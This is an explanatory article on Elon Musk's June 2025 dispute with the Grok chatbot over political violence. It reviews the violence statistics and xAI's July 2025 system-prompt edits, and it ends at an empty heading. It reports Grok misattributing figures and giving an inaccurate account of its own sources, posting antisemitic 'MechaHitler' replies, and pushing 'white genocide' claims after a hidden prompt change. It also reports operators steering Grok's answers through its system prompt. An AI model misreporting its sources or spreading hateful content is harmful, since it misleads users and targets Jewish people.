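# Elon Musk's "major fail" reply to Grok on political violence, June 2025

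## What Grok said and how Musk replied

On 17 June 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been "more frequent and deadly". Elon Musk, who controlled both X and xAI, replied that this was a "major fail" and "objectively false", that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and that he was "working on it". Companies often adjust their chatbots and seldom explain why, but Musk publicly linked a planned change to a political answer he disliked.

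### Grok, @grok and the system prompt

Grok is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write replies to what users type. Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build it, and the first version appeared that November. The company has been part of SpaceX since February 2026 and has since changed its name. Musk had earlier sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had come to see ChatGPT as politically compromised. *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (Berkowitz, 2025) describes Grok as his "anti-woke" competitor to it. Musk's own phrase for the goal, as Gold reported for CNN in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*, was "maximally truth seeking", which is compatible with "anti-woke" only if no true answer sounds "woke".

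The June 2025 exchange involved Grok's public account on X, @grok, rather than the private chats in its app. The automated account answers users who tag it in a post, typically within seconds. Someone who doubts a claim writes "@grok is this true?" underneath it, and the answer appears publicly in the thread. PolitiFact notes that these answers often run to fewer than 450 characters, which leaves room for a verdict and a source or two but little to discuss definitions.

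*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 such exchanges from 7 March 2025, the day Grok joined X's public threads, to 28 May. About four in five requests were replies to existing posts. Requests for information made up 36.6 percent, requests to verify a claim 17.8 percent, and debate, which includes prompts like "Who is right?", 12.5 percent. Politics was the most common topic, at 38 percent. So by June it was ordinary for users to ask @grok to judge a political argument. The study also found that Grok's replies typically reached few people, but Musk, who replied to this one, had some 221 million followers.

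*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count by Renault and colleagues of about 1.56 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The users who turned to Grok skewed Republican. In the same work, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3, the model of early 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. Grok's judgment on contested posts is therefore respectable but far from infallible, about as dependable as one more human opinion.

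An owner who dislikes a chatbot's answers can intervene at several levels. The most superficial is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the chatbot processes before each user's message, normally without the user seeing it. Editing the prompt doesn't change the model, but it changes the replies because the model starts from different text. An instruction to disregard certain sources will affect answers wherever those sources would have come up, and sometimes where they would not. Two computer scientists quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* described editing the prompt as the way to change a bot's output extremely fast, if one does not care what else it disrupts.

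Retraining goes deeper, altering the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, through further training on data the company has chosen. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Gold that rebuilding a model to remove everything Musk disliked would take a great deal of time and money and would make it "almost certainly worse", because it would remove data and add a bias. Dan Neely, who runs a company that protects celebrities from deepfakes, expected an intermediate approach, in which xAI would keep most of its existing weights and data labels and rework them only in the areas Musk saw as problems. Musk did not say which approach he meant by "working on it". Two days later, *Elon Musk says he wants to “fix” Grok* (Andrei, 2025) noted that xAI had not said either.

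### The Minnesota shootings

Early on Saturday 14 June 2025, a gunman shot two Democratic legislators in Minnesota and their spouses. Melissa Hortman, a state representative and former Speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband Mark died. State Senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette survived with severe wounds.

Within hours, while police were still hunting for the gunman, Musk shared a post that blamed a string of killings on the left and added, "The far left is murderously violent." *Elon Musk’s claim that ‘the left is murderously violent’ debunked* (Tom, 2025) reports that a user then asked @grok why the left was so murderously violent, and Grok replied that the claim "isn't backed by evidence". Grok said the incidents in question showed no clear ties to left-wing groups and that motives were often individual or unclear. It cited the January 6 attack on the Capitol and the 2020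 riots as examples from either side, and called generalisations about both sides an oversimplification.

Two Republican senators made claims similar to Musk's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Bernie Moreno, and Mike Lee of Utah posted a photograph of the suspect, Vance Boelter, suggesting that this is what happens when "Marxists don't get their way". Lee later deleted the post. The theory that Boelter was on the left rested partly on the fact that Minnesota's Democratic governor, Tim Walz, had reappointed him to an advisory board, which the Inquirer's columnist described as nonpartisan and not really political. Reporters soon described Boelter as an anti-abortion supporter of Donald Trump, and the hit list that investigators attributed to him held at least 45 names, all of them Democrats. Before the "major fail" post, Musk had already taken a public position on the question, and Grok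 had already contradicted him on it once.

### The thread of 17 June

Gizmodo's *Elon Says He’s Working to ‘Fix’ Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) is the fullest account of the incident. The exchange began when Gunther Eagleman, a pseudonymous political account, posted that support for "the violent Democrat Party" had collapsed. Another account, @GrokChecker1, replied: "@grok since 2016 has the left or right been more violent?" The question was about the word "violent" rather than Eagleman's claim about the party's popularity. It gave a starting year but didn't define violence, and counting deaths, attacks, riots or burnt shops could each have given a different ranking.

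Grok answered that data "suggests" right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly, and gave the Capitol riot and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso as examples. It said left-wing violence was rising, especially during the protests of 2020, but was "less lethal, often targeting property". It named the news agency Reuters and the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, as sources for the claim that right-wing attacks accounted for most deadly incidents. Grok qualified its answer by adding that surveys showed both sides increasingly willing to justify violence, that bias in reporting might skew perceptions, and that attribution "remains contentious due to varying definitions of violence".

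Musk did not address the qualifications in Grok's answer. He wrote, "Major fail, as this is objectively false," and then, "Grok is parroting legacy media. Working on it." The complaint about legacy media has some basis, since one of the two sources Grok named was a news agency. But a claim can come from Reuters and still be true, so the charge of falsehood needed its own support. Grok's answer also gave grounds for a milder objection, that the ranking depends on what counts as political violence and who does the counting. Musk did not make that objection, and calling the claim "objectively false" leaves no room for differing definitions.

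Someone then asked @grok whether it agreed with Musk, and it replied that it did not "fully agree". This second answer cited "the PNAS study", meaning the scientific journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group that keeps a dataset of terrorist attacks and plots. Based on these sources, it counted 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths since 2016, against 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths. According to Serrano, in *'Major Fail'*, it added that its analysis relied on "academic and think tank data, not media narratives". That statement deserves less weight than the figures, because a language model generates it like any other reply and has no log of what produced its previous one. Grok's first answer had also cited the news agency Reuters. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot,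 Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) supported the direction of Grok's comparison, if not the exact numbers.

Accounts differ slightly on when the exchange took place. Gizmodo places it late on Tuesday and prints a screenshot that it dates to 17 June, and Serrano also dates the question to Tuesday. The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a ‘major fail’* puts the question on Wednesday morning and Musk's reply late on Tuesday, which would mean he replied before the question was asked. Perhaps the newspaper gave one time in London time and the other in American time. Tuesday 17 June is the date that fits. Gizmodo also wrongly calls Hortman a state senator; she sat in the House.

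Musk gave no figures with his reply. Gizmodo sent X questions the next morning and CNN later asked xAI for comment, but neither outlet reported an answer or any data from Musk or the company to support his claim that Grok's answer was "objectively false". On 21 June, after announcing that a coming version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", Musk invited X users to submit "divisive facts" for its training that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Other conservatives came closest to making a factual case. The Daily Beast's *Musk Rages at His Own AI for Its Take on Right-Wing Violence* reports that they cited the murder of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, and the shooting of two Israeli embassy staff members in Washington as signs that left-wing violence was growing. That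 may be so, but Grok had also said it was rising, and a recent rise is compatible with a lower total than right-wing violence since 2016.

### Earlier quarrels and earlier changes

Readers in June took "working on it" seriously because someone at xAI had changed Grok's political answers before. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt told Grok to ignore all sources that "mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Until then, Grok had been naming Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported the explanation from Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer. He said a recruit from OpenAI who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added the line after seeing negative posts on X, thinking it would help. xAI removed the instruction.

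The second case was far more conspicuous. For several hours on 14 May 2025, @grok's replies to unrelated questions included remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk, who was born there, has often promoted. One user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning Pacific time, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It never said who had made the change. Many people suspected Musk, but nobody has produced evidence that he was responsible. Some users got replies from Grok stating that its creators had instructed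 it to treat the genocide as real, but Platformer rightly cautions against trusting a chatbot's account of its own instructions.

Both changes were made in the system prompt, and users quickly noticed them. Steering during training is harder for outsiders to detect. Musk Watch, a publication that covers Musk, cites a Business Insider report that xAI had told its "tutors", the workers who label and grade training examples, to be wary of "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The company regarded this as correcting an existing bias. Musk blamed the bias on the internet, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense". Babuschkin blamed ChatGPT-written text in Grok's training data and called filtering it out "a struggle".

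The complaint about "legacy media" was not new. In May, Grok had cited The Atlantic and the BBC in finding no evidence that George Soros, Bill Gates and the Ford Foundation were hijacking federal grants. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk continues to rage at his chatbot for citing facts* recounts that Musk responded, "This is embarrassing." He was happy to share output that criticized such outlets. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he posted a screenshot of a Grok answer that called a technology news site, "like most legacy media", garbage. Sometimes, though, Musk was clearly right to correct the chatbot. On 8 June, Grok told a user that a Musk post shown in a fabricated screenshot had "likely existed and was deleted", and Musk pointed out that he never wrote it.

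### First reactions

Conservative users had been saying since late 2023 that Grok leaned left, and in June they focused on Musk's agreement and his promise to act. The clearest supportive account, The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk vows to update Grok after chatbot uses Media Matters*, covers a dispute three days after the "major fail" post. Catturd, a popular pro-Trump account, objected that Grok was describing him in terms taken from Rolling Stone and from Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media. Musk told Grok "Shame on you", called its sourcing terrible, and wrote, "You are being updated this week". Catturd was delighted that Musk "actually took up for me and agreed with me". The Post Millennial warned AI builders that even a model meant to challenge the status quo will end up parroting it unless it is carefully managed.

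This is a serious argument about sources. A model trained on published text inherits any slant the publishers have, so someone who distrusts those publishers has no reason to trust the model's summary. Musk was also suing Media Matters, the source in question, at the time. But the argument does not apply very well to the 17 June thread, because a congressional auditor and a dataset of attacks are not open to the same objection as a magazine's description of an influencer.

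The press was mostly hostile. Andrei called the plan "propaganda engineering". Axios' *AI+* (2025) described Musk as putting his thumb on history's scale and warned that AI, already prone to convincing errors, could become more dangerous if steered toward preferred answers. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley lecturer who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told Gold that this was the start of a long fight over whether AI systems must give factual information or whether their makers "can just simply tip the scales". A source close to the matter gave Gold a calmer account, saying that Musk's advisers had told him Grok "can't just be molded" into his point of view and that he understood this.

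VentureBeat, a technology publication with many business readers, criticised Musk on commercial grounds. Its writer, who declared a vote for Kamala Harris in 2024, asked how a company could build on Grok when its owner had openly said he would influence its answers. If a brokerage used Grok to summarise market news and Grok played down trouble at Tesla or SpaceX, the firm would trade on worse information and might never find out why. The article also recalled that Silicon Valley investors had mocked Google when its Gemini model drew America's founders as people of various races, and asked why the same people were now silent. Frosst similarly thought that a model made to reflect Musk's beliefs would be worse for anyone who did not share them, though as the co-founder of a competing firm he had an interest in saying so.

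The risk to a business depended on how xAI changed Grok. Developers use Grok through an API, which gives them the model without the instructions xAI writes for its own apps. A line added to @grok's system prompt would therefore not have affected the brokerage, but retraining the model would have, and Musk was now promising to retrain it.

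## What the counts of political violence show

Grok claimed that right-wing violence since 2016 had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence. The two claims need separate tests, because a series of arson attacks on empty offices would raise the number of incidents but not the number of deaths. The US government has no central terrorism database, as RSIS's *Western Far-Right Terrorism in 2025 and Beyond* notes, so most of the evidence comes from think tanks, universities and newspapers. Their staff read news reports and court papers and decide which incidents to count. An incident in these counts usually means one attack or one foiled plot.

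### Where Grok's figures came from

Grok's second answer gave 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths. These figures all appear in an April 2021 Washington Post analysis of CSIS data, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The rise of domestic terrorism is fueled mostly by far-right extremists*. The Post's counts ran from 2015 to January 2021, but Grok presented them as if they covered 2016 to June 2025. The totals therefore include the 2015 massacre at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, and omit the 2022 massacre at a grocery store in Buffalo, New York. Michigan Public (2025) lists both among the killings behind a long-standing official view that the far right was the most "lethal and persistent" domestic threat.

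The match also weakens Grok's denial that it had relied on media narratives, because a newspaper had published the same totals. This is little evidence about whether the totals were right, since the underlying records belonged to CSIS and a newspaper could have added them up correctly. Still, Musk's remark about legacy media described the source of the numbers more accurately than Grok's denial did.

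Grok's other source was "the PNAS study", almost certainly *A comparison of political violence by left-wing, right-wing and Islamist extremists* (2022), by Jasko, LaFree and colleagues. They studied 1,563 people from a database of Americans with links to ideological crime, whose activities came to light between 1948 and 2018. About 59 percent were right-wing, 23 percent left-wing and the rest Islamist. The researchers classed an act as violent if there was strong evidence that the person had conspired to kill or injure, even if the attempt failed. They classed vandalism and arson by people who took care to hurt nobody as non-violent. The probability that an act was violent was 0.61 for the right, 0.33 for the left and 0.62 for Islamists. The gap between left and right persisted after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, criminal record and decade.

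These conditional probabilities measure how likely an extremist's act was to be violent, given that the person was already in the database, so a small movement could have a very high probability while committing few attacks. Multiplying the probabilities by the size of each group gives about 560 violent right-wing individuals and 120 violent left-wing ones. These totals count people rather than incidents, and they cover seventy years, only the last three of which fall within Grok's period. The study makes Grok's ranking more plausible, but none of the numbers Grok gave for it can be derived from the study.

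### The GAO and Reuters reports

GAO's *Countering Violent Extremism* (2017) supports, almost word for word, the statement in Grok's first answer that right-wing attacks account for most deadly incidents. It uses a University of Maryland database to list 85 deadly attacks by domestic extremists between 12 September 2001 and the end of 2016. Far-right extremists carried out 62 of them, killing 106 people, and radical Islamists carried out the other 23, killing 119. The list includes no deadly attacks by far-left extremists.

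That period overlaps with the one the user asked about only in 2016. The zero for the left also depends on the database's narrow definition of the far left as people with extreme views on animal rights and the environment. In July 2016 a gunman with black nationalist sympathies killed five police officers in Dallas. CSIS classes black nationalism as a left-wing motive, but the GAO's figures have no category for it. A later GAO report, from 2023, counts 231 domestic terrorism incidents from 2010 to 2021 and finds that racially or ethnically motivated extremists committed the most violent ones. That category overlaps heavily with white supremacy but is not the same as the right.

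Grok's reply did not specify which Reuters report it meant, but an investigation from August 2023 fits best. Reuters identified 213 cases of political violence since the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. In one case, described in Insurance Journal's *Political Violence in Polarized US at Its Worst Since 1970s* (2023), a neighbour killed an Ohio man. The man's wife said the neighbour believed he was a Democrat. The cases included 39 deaths, according to the Portland broadcaster KGW. Reuters identified a clear political leaning in 14 of the fatal attacks, and a summary by NCJA, a criminal justice association, says that most of the deadly violence came from the right. By October 2024 the tally had reached at least 300 cases, according to Kitco's *New cases of political violence roil US ahead of contentious election* (2024).

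This Is Common Sense's *Violence on the Rise* (2023) objected that starting the count on 6 January 2021 "conveniently stacks the deck" by leaving out the riots of 2020. The start date was defensible for Reuters' purposes, but it left a gap for Grok's, because the user had asked about 2016 onward and neither the 2017 GAO report nor the Reuters investigation covers 2017 to 2020. Those years include the El Paso shooting and the unrest after a police officer murdered George Floyd.

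### The newer counts

CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), published three months after the exchange, is the closest thing to a direct test. It draws on 750 attacks and plots between January 1994 and 4 July 2025, so it covers the user's period almost exactly. It counts 41 left-wing incidents since 2016. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports 152 right-wing incidents for the same period from the same data. CSIS's average of 20 right-wing incidents a year from 2011 to 2024 suggests a total nearer 180, so using 152 does not favor Grok's claim. Over the past decade, left-wing attackers killed 13 people, right-wing attackers 112 and jihadists 82.

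The ratio of right-wing to left-wing violence is therefore 3.7 to 1 in incidents and 8.6 to 1 in deaths, compared with 4.0 to 1 and 4.8 to 1 in Grok's old figures. The incident ratio barely changed, even though the dataset shrank from 980 incidents in 2021 to 750 in 2025 while covering more than four additional years. The *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) gives only a general explanation, that CSIS staff have refined the definitions and coding rules and that earlier figures "may not be replicable".

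The details suggest that the 2025 version excludes more property damage than the 2021 version did. The 2021 version had 25 left-wing incidents in 2020, including attempts to derail trains in protest at an oil pipeline and attacks on police buildings, some with graffiti. The 2025 version averages four left-wing incidents a year from 2016 to 2024, or about 36 in nine years, so it probably omits many of the 2020 incidents. Byman and McCabe (2025), who wrote the CSIS report, confirm in *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism* that CSIS now generally leaves out attacks aimed only at property. The exceptions are cases that carry an implicit threat to life, mostly arson at religious buildings, abortion-related sites and political offices. Whatever the exact rule changes were, they removed both left-wing and right-wing incidents.

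Newspapers paid more attention to another finding in the report. In the first half of 2025, CSIS recorded five left-wing incidents and one right-wing incident, the killing of Melissa Hortman and her husband. Left-wing incidents had not outnumbered right-wing ones in any earlier year of the data. If the user had asked Grok about 2025 alone, calling right-wing violence "more frequent" would have been wrong by this measure, but calling it "more deadly" would have been right, because none of the five left-wing incidents killed anyone.

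CSIS data for the whole of 2025 show a smaller gap between left and right. Political Wire's *Antigovernment Violence Hits a 30-Year High* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that CSIS attributed ten attacks and plots against the government to the extreme left and eight to the extreme right. By July, CSIS had found only one right-wing incident of any kind, so either the right became active again in the second half of the year or CSIS reclassified some earlier cases. WaterISAC's *Center for Strategic and International Studies* (2026) gives 40 attacks and 31 deaths for the year across all ideologies. Even if left-wing attackers had carried out all 40, the totals from 2016 to the end of 2025 would be about 76 for the left and at least 151 for the right.

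In February 2026, the libertarian Cato Institute published a count of political killings from 1975 to 2025. It counted only killings, arguing that researchers rarely miscount murders and have no agreed way to weigh a foiled plot against an injury. Excluding the two largest attacks, September 11 and the Oklahoma City bombing, right-wing terrorists killed 195 people and left-wing terrorists killed 68. Since 2008, right-wing terrorists have killed 3.5 times as many people as left-wing terrorists. The paper also cites a 2024 National Institute of Justice report, which attributed 520 deaths since 1990 to the far right and 78 to the far left.

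| Count | Period | Incidents, right and left | Deaths, right and left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Sept 2001 to 2016 | 62 and 0 (deadly attacks only) | 106 and 0 |
| Washington Post analysis, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | 2015 to Jan 2021 | 267 and 66 | 91 and 19 |
| CSIS, with Axios | 2016 to July 2025; deaths over "the past decade" | 152 and 41 | 112 and 13 |
| CSIS | Jan to July 2025 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 0 |
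| Cato Institute | 2008 to 2025 | killings only | about 146 and 42 |

The counts agree on which side has killed more people but differ widely over individual cases. After Charlie Kirk's assassination in September 2025, TIME reported an earlier version of the Cato count, which attributed 54 percent of 81 deaths over five years to right-wing attackers and 22 percent, or about 18 deaths, to left-wing attackers. CSIS counts only two deaths from left-wing attacks since 2020, or three with Kirk. The gap over the same few years is so large that the researchers are plainly applying different rules.

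### What the counts leave out

Musk never set out a case against Grok's ranking, but a reasonable one starts with the summer of 2020. According to the Post's 2021 article, CSIS excluded many violent events from the 2020 unrest because analysts could not determine whether the attackers had a political motive. Byman and McCabe describe a broader rule that leaves out riots, which they regard as largely spontaneous and partly opportunistic, but includes premeditated attacks carried out under cover of a riot. Most of the burning of shops and cars in 2020 is therefore missing from the data, though a person who asks which side has been "more violent" may well be thinking of it.

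An appendix to CSIS's report lists other exclusions. CSIS left out more than 20 attacks on Tesla cars and premises between January and April 2025, which it classes as economic vandalism. Musk had reason to remember these because his company was the target. CSIS also left out most clashes at protests against immigration enforcement. It classed three attacks linked to the war in Gaza as "ethnonationalist" rather than left-wing, including the shooting of the two Israeli embassy staff members that conservatives raised in June. CSIS concedes that other definitions "might legitimately include these". ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by contrast, counts two incidents connected with the Israel-Hamas war among seven tied to left-wing causes in 2025. Hot Air's *The Left-Wing Terrorism That Doesn't Count* (2025) made the conservative complaint about the CSIS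 exclusions in its headline.

The counts also depend on how each attack is labelled. The Anti-Defamation League, which tracks extremism and antisemitism, found that right-wing extremists committed every extremist-related murder of 2024, but CSIS counts the December 2024 killing of the UnitedHealthcare executive Brian Thompson as left-wing terrorism. Byman and McCabe acknowledge that such choices involve "a high degree of subjectivity". They note that the El Paso gunman mixed white supremacy with environmentalism, traditionally a concern of the left, and that they had to choose one label. The Cato Institute found no good direct evidence that the man who shot at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in 2024 had a political motive, though many conservatives regard the shooting as an attack from the left. The gunman left no explanation and had also looked up Joe Biden's appearances.

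Foiled plots are probably undercounted on both sides, since police don't publicise all of them. Byman and McCabe add that the number of known plots depends partly on where police look. These problems make any precise ratio of plots less reliable, but they don't obviously favour either side and don't affect the count of deaths.

Critics on the other side thought CSIS was too hard on the left. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* argued that five incidents could not support a claim of a reversal and that CSIS might have missed right-wing cases. It pointed to two events from the week after the report's release, a plot against a pride parade in Texas and an attack on a Mormon congregation in Michigan that killed four people. The first criticism is sound. One of the five left-wing incidents involved a woman who carried two petrol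 bombs to the National Mall in Washington and then turned herself in, and Byman and McCabe accept that reasonable people could leave it out. The Michigan example is weaker because the Cato Institute attributes that attack to hatred of Mormons and counts it as neither left-wing nor right-wing.

To check whether its labels depended on one person's judgement, the Cato Institute had four people classify the attackers independently. They were the paper's author, two former Cato interns and a Dartmouth undergraduate. They agreed 95.7 percent of the time. Some agreement would arise by luck, so the paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which is

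$$\kappa = \frac{P_0 - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_0$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The result was 0.939, which implies a chance agreement of around 30 percent. This is good evidence that different people can apply Cato's labels consistently. It is no evidence that the labels are the right ones, and it can't settle which killings belong on the list in the first place, where most of the political argument lies.

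### Which parts of Grok's answer hold

Right-wing violence is more deadly under nearly every definition. CSIS counts 13 deaths from left-wing attacks, and adding Kirk and the two embassy staff members makes 16. The Cato Institute looked at the 19 most prominent homicides in the 2020 riots and found that the dead were mainly looters shot by police or property owners, and victims of ordinary crime. Adding all 19 to the left's total would be unjustified, but even that would bring it only to 35, against 112 for the right. The Cato Institute warns that a single catastrophic attack could reverse the order. The El Paso shooting alone, with 23 deaths, accounts for about a fifth of the right-wing total.

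Whether right-wing violence is "more frequent" depends much more on the definition. Right-wing terrorist attacks and plots outnumber left-wing ones by nearly four to one, 152 to 41. Adding the Tesla and Gaza-related attacks raises the left's total to about 64. The left could plausibly come out ahead only if one counted each fire and assault in the 2020 unrest separately, and that count would have to treat the Capitol riot the same way. CSIS counts the riot as one incident, although prosecutors charged more than 1,000 people over it.

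Grok was also right that left-wing violence was rising and often targeted property. Of the 35 left-wing attacks in the past decade, 20 relied mainly on arson or incendiary devices. But left-wing attackers also targeted people, and ten of the 13 people they killed were police officers shot in ambushes. The Capitol riot was a poor example of an incident "causing significant fatalities". The best-known death there was that of Ashli Babbitt, a rioter shot by a police officer, and the Cato Institute does not count it as a terrorist killing.

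Musk's claim that Grok's answer was "objectively false" is wrong if political violence is measured by deaths. If it is measured by frequency, the claim would need a definition that Musk did not offer. Grok's worst errors were in its second answer, where it attached precise figures to the wrong years and credited them partly to a study that contains no such count. Correcting those errors would not have changed its ranking. No attack in the following weeks came close to closing the gap of about 100 deaths, so new attacks cannot explain why Grok later gave the opposite answer.

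## How Grok's instructions and answers changed in July 2025

Within days of saying he was "working on it", Musk announced a plan to retrain Grok on a corrected body of text. Separately, xAI edited Grok's system prompt at least five times between 6 and 15 July. Only the prompt edits had an effect that outsiders could measure. When The New York Times later asked Grok the question about left-wing and right-wing violence under the 6 July prompt, Grok named the left.

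### The retraining plan

In a June post, Musk said a new model, which he called Grok 3.5 or maybe Grok 4, would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", the text that language models learn from, adding what was missing and deleting errors. xAI would "then retrain on that". Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes his reason, that there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". A foundation model is the large general-purpose model underneath a chatbot. The model making the corrections has itself learned from the uncorrected text, so someone has to decide what counts as an error, and Musk had just treated Grok's answer on political violence as one.

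Musk asked the public for "divisive facts" to train Grok. According to Axios, the suggestions included Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found users claiming that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Neither article reports that xAI trained Grok on any of these replies, so they are evidence only of what an open call on X attracts.

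The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984*, in which the ruling party rewrites old records to fit its current line. He thought Musk had come to it because developers of large models need so much text that they all train on more or less the same internet, so their models express similar, rather bland opinions. In his view, Grok was perhaps a little closer to the centre than its rivals but nowhere near Musk's views, and making a model stand out therefore requires changing its training data. Marcus doubted that this would be easy, because the internet is too big to edit by hand, automatic editing would be hard to get to Musk's satisfaction, and a model trained on altered text might do worse on standard tests.

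Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her in 2022, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive" but that she could imagine xAI trying. Cheaper methods include having people grade a finished model's answers and training it further to produce the kind they reward, or training a smaller model on a larger one's output while adding a slant. Chowdhury thought other companies were already discussing such things and that Musk was "just dumb enough to say the quiet part out loud".

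xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, less than three weeks after the announcement, which is very little time to rewrite a training corpus and build a model on it. Musk's own remarks suggest that it hadn't happened. On 12 July, in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he complained that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" and said that the next foundation model, V7, should be much better. The ambition to rewrite reference knowledge resurfaced later that year in Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, but it can't account for the answers Grok gave in early July.

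### The edits of 6 July

xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after the "white genocide" incident in May. The prompt was already wary of the press at that point. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be Non-Woke or Truthful, Not Both* quotes an instruction that Grok was "extremely skeptical" and did "not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". If that line was still in place on 17 June, it did not stop Grok from citing Reuters.

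On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. xAI changed Grok's published prompt two days later, at 7:01 on Sunday evening Eastern time, according to The Verge's report *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates the change to Monday, but The Verge's date is more convincing because its report gives the time to the minute. The Verge added that xAI might have made other changes that it did not publish, which seems quite likely because Musk announced the improvement before the published prompt changed.

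Two of the new lines are relevant to the June dispute. They instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were "well substantiated". The first goes further than the May wording. A reader who doesn't defer to a newspaper can still check an article and find it accurate, but assuming bias means judging the article before checking it.

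Read literally, though, the media line gave Grok no reason to change its answer about violence, because a count of attacks is not a "subjective viewpoint". In the version xAI published on 15 July, the same passage instructs Grok to use "diverse sources representing all parties" for questions that call for "analysis of current events, subjective claims, or statistics". That guidance is reasonable for a question with contested definitions. A careful human researcher following it might well have reported the same ranking and added a paragraph on the 2020 riots.

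Language models don't follow instructions so literally. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public that models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. A sentence about biased media can make a model more likely to express opinions that the sentence does not logically require, because such sentences tend to appear alongside those opinions in the training text. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence "can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

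Users soon complained that Grok had moved to the right. It told one of them that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and pointed to "needed reforms like Project 2025", the foundation's programme for a Republican administration. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded a nonprofit that explains AI risks, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new prompt was more aggressive than earlier ones. A screenshot chosen by a suspicious user is weak evidence of a general shift. Within two days, attention had moved to a much worse set of screenshots.

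### The posts of 8 July

On 8 July, @grok began posting antisemitic remarks. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok replied with insinuations about Jewish surnames, named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with the "problem", and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. xAI disabled the account's replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time.

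The NPR report carried by Michigan Public linked the posts to the line permitting Grok to be "politically incorrect", and xAI deleted that line the same day. In its own investigation, published on 12 July, which *Groks instructies* reprints, xAI instead attributed the posts to a change to the code around @grok. The change took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, some 31 hours after the edit to the published prompt. It attached outdated instructions to whatever the bot received, and these stayed active for 16 hours.

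To find out which instructions mattered, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the text and checking whether the bad behaviour stopped. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another had it match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third had it reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. With these lines in place, Grok kept to the tone a thread had started with, so it gave antisemitic replies in antisemitic threads. Musk had offered a similar explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

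The outdated instructions also included the May line about mainstream authority and media, but xAI did not blame that line or the two lines of 6 July for the Hitler posts. If xAI's account is right, the posts are not evidence of how the edits on media bias affected Grok's political answers. The account fits the timing and xAI's statement that no other service running on Grok was affected. KTVZ, carrying a CNN report, noted that people could still talk to Grok in its private tab after xAI froze the public account. Still, xAI was investigating itself, and a coding mistake is less embarrassing than a deliberate instruction. The company did not report testing whether the outdated lines would have been as harmful without the "politically incorrect" line beside them.

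The prompts xAI published are an incomplete record of Grok's instructions. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending the politically correct does not appear anywhere in their history. xAI was updating its public repository by hand, and for at least 16 hours @grok ran on text that was not in it.

### The versions of 11 and 15 July

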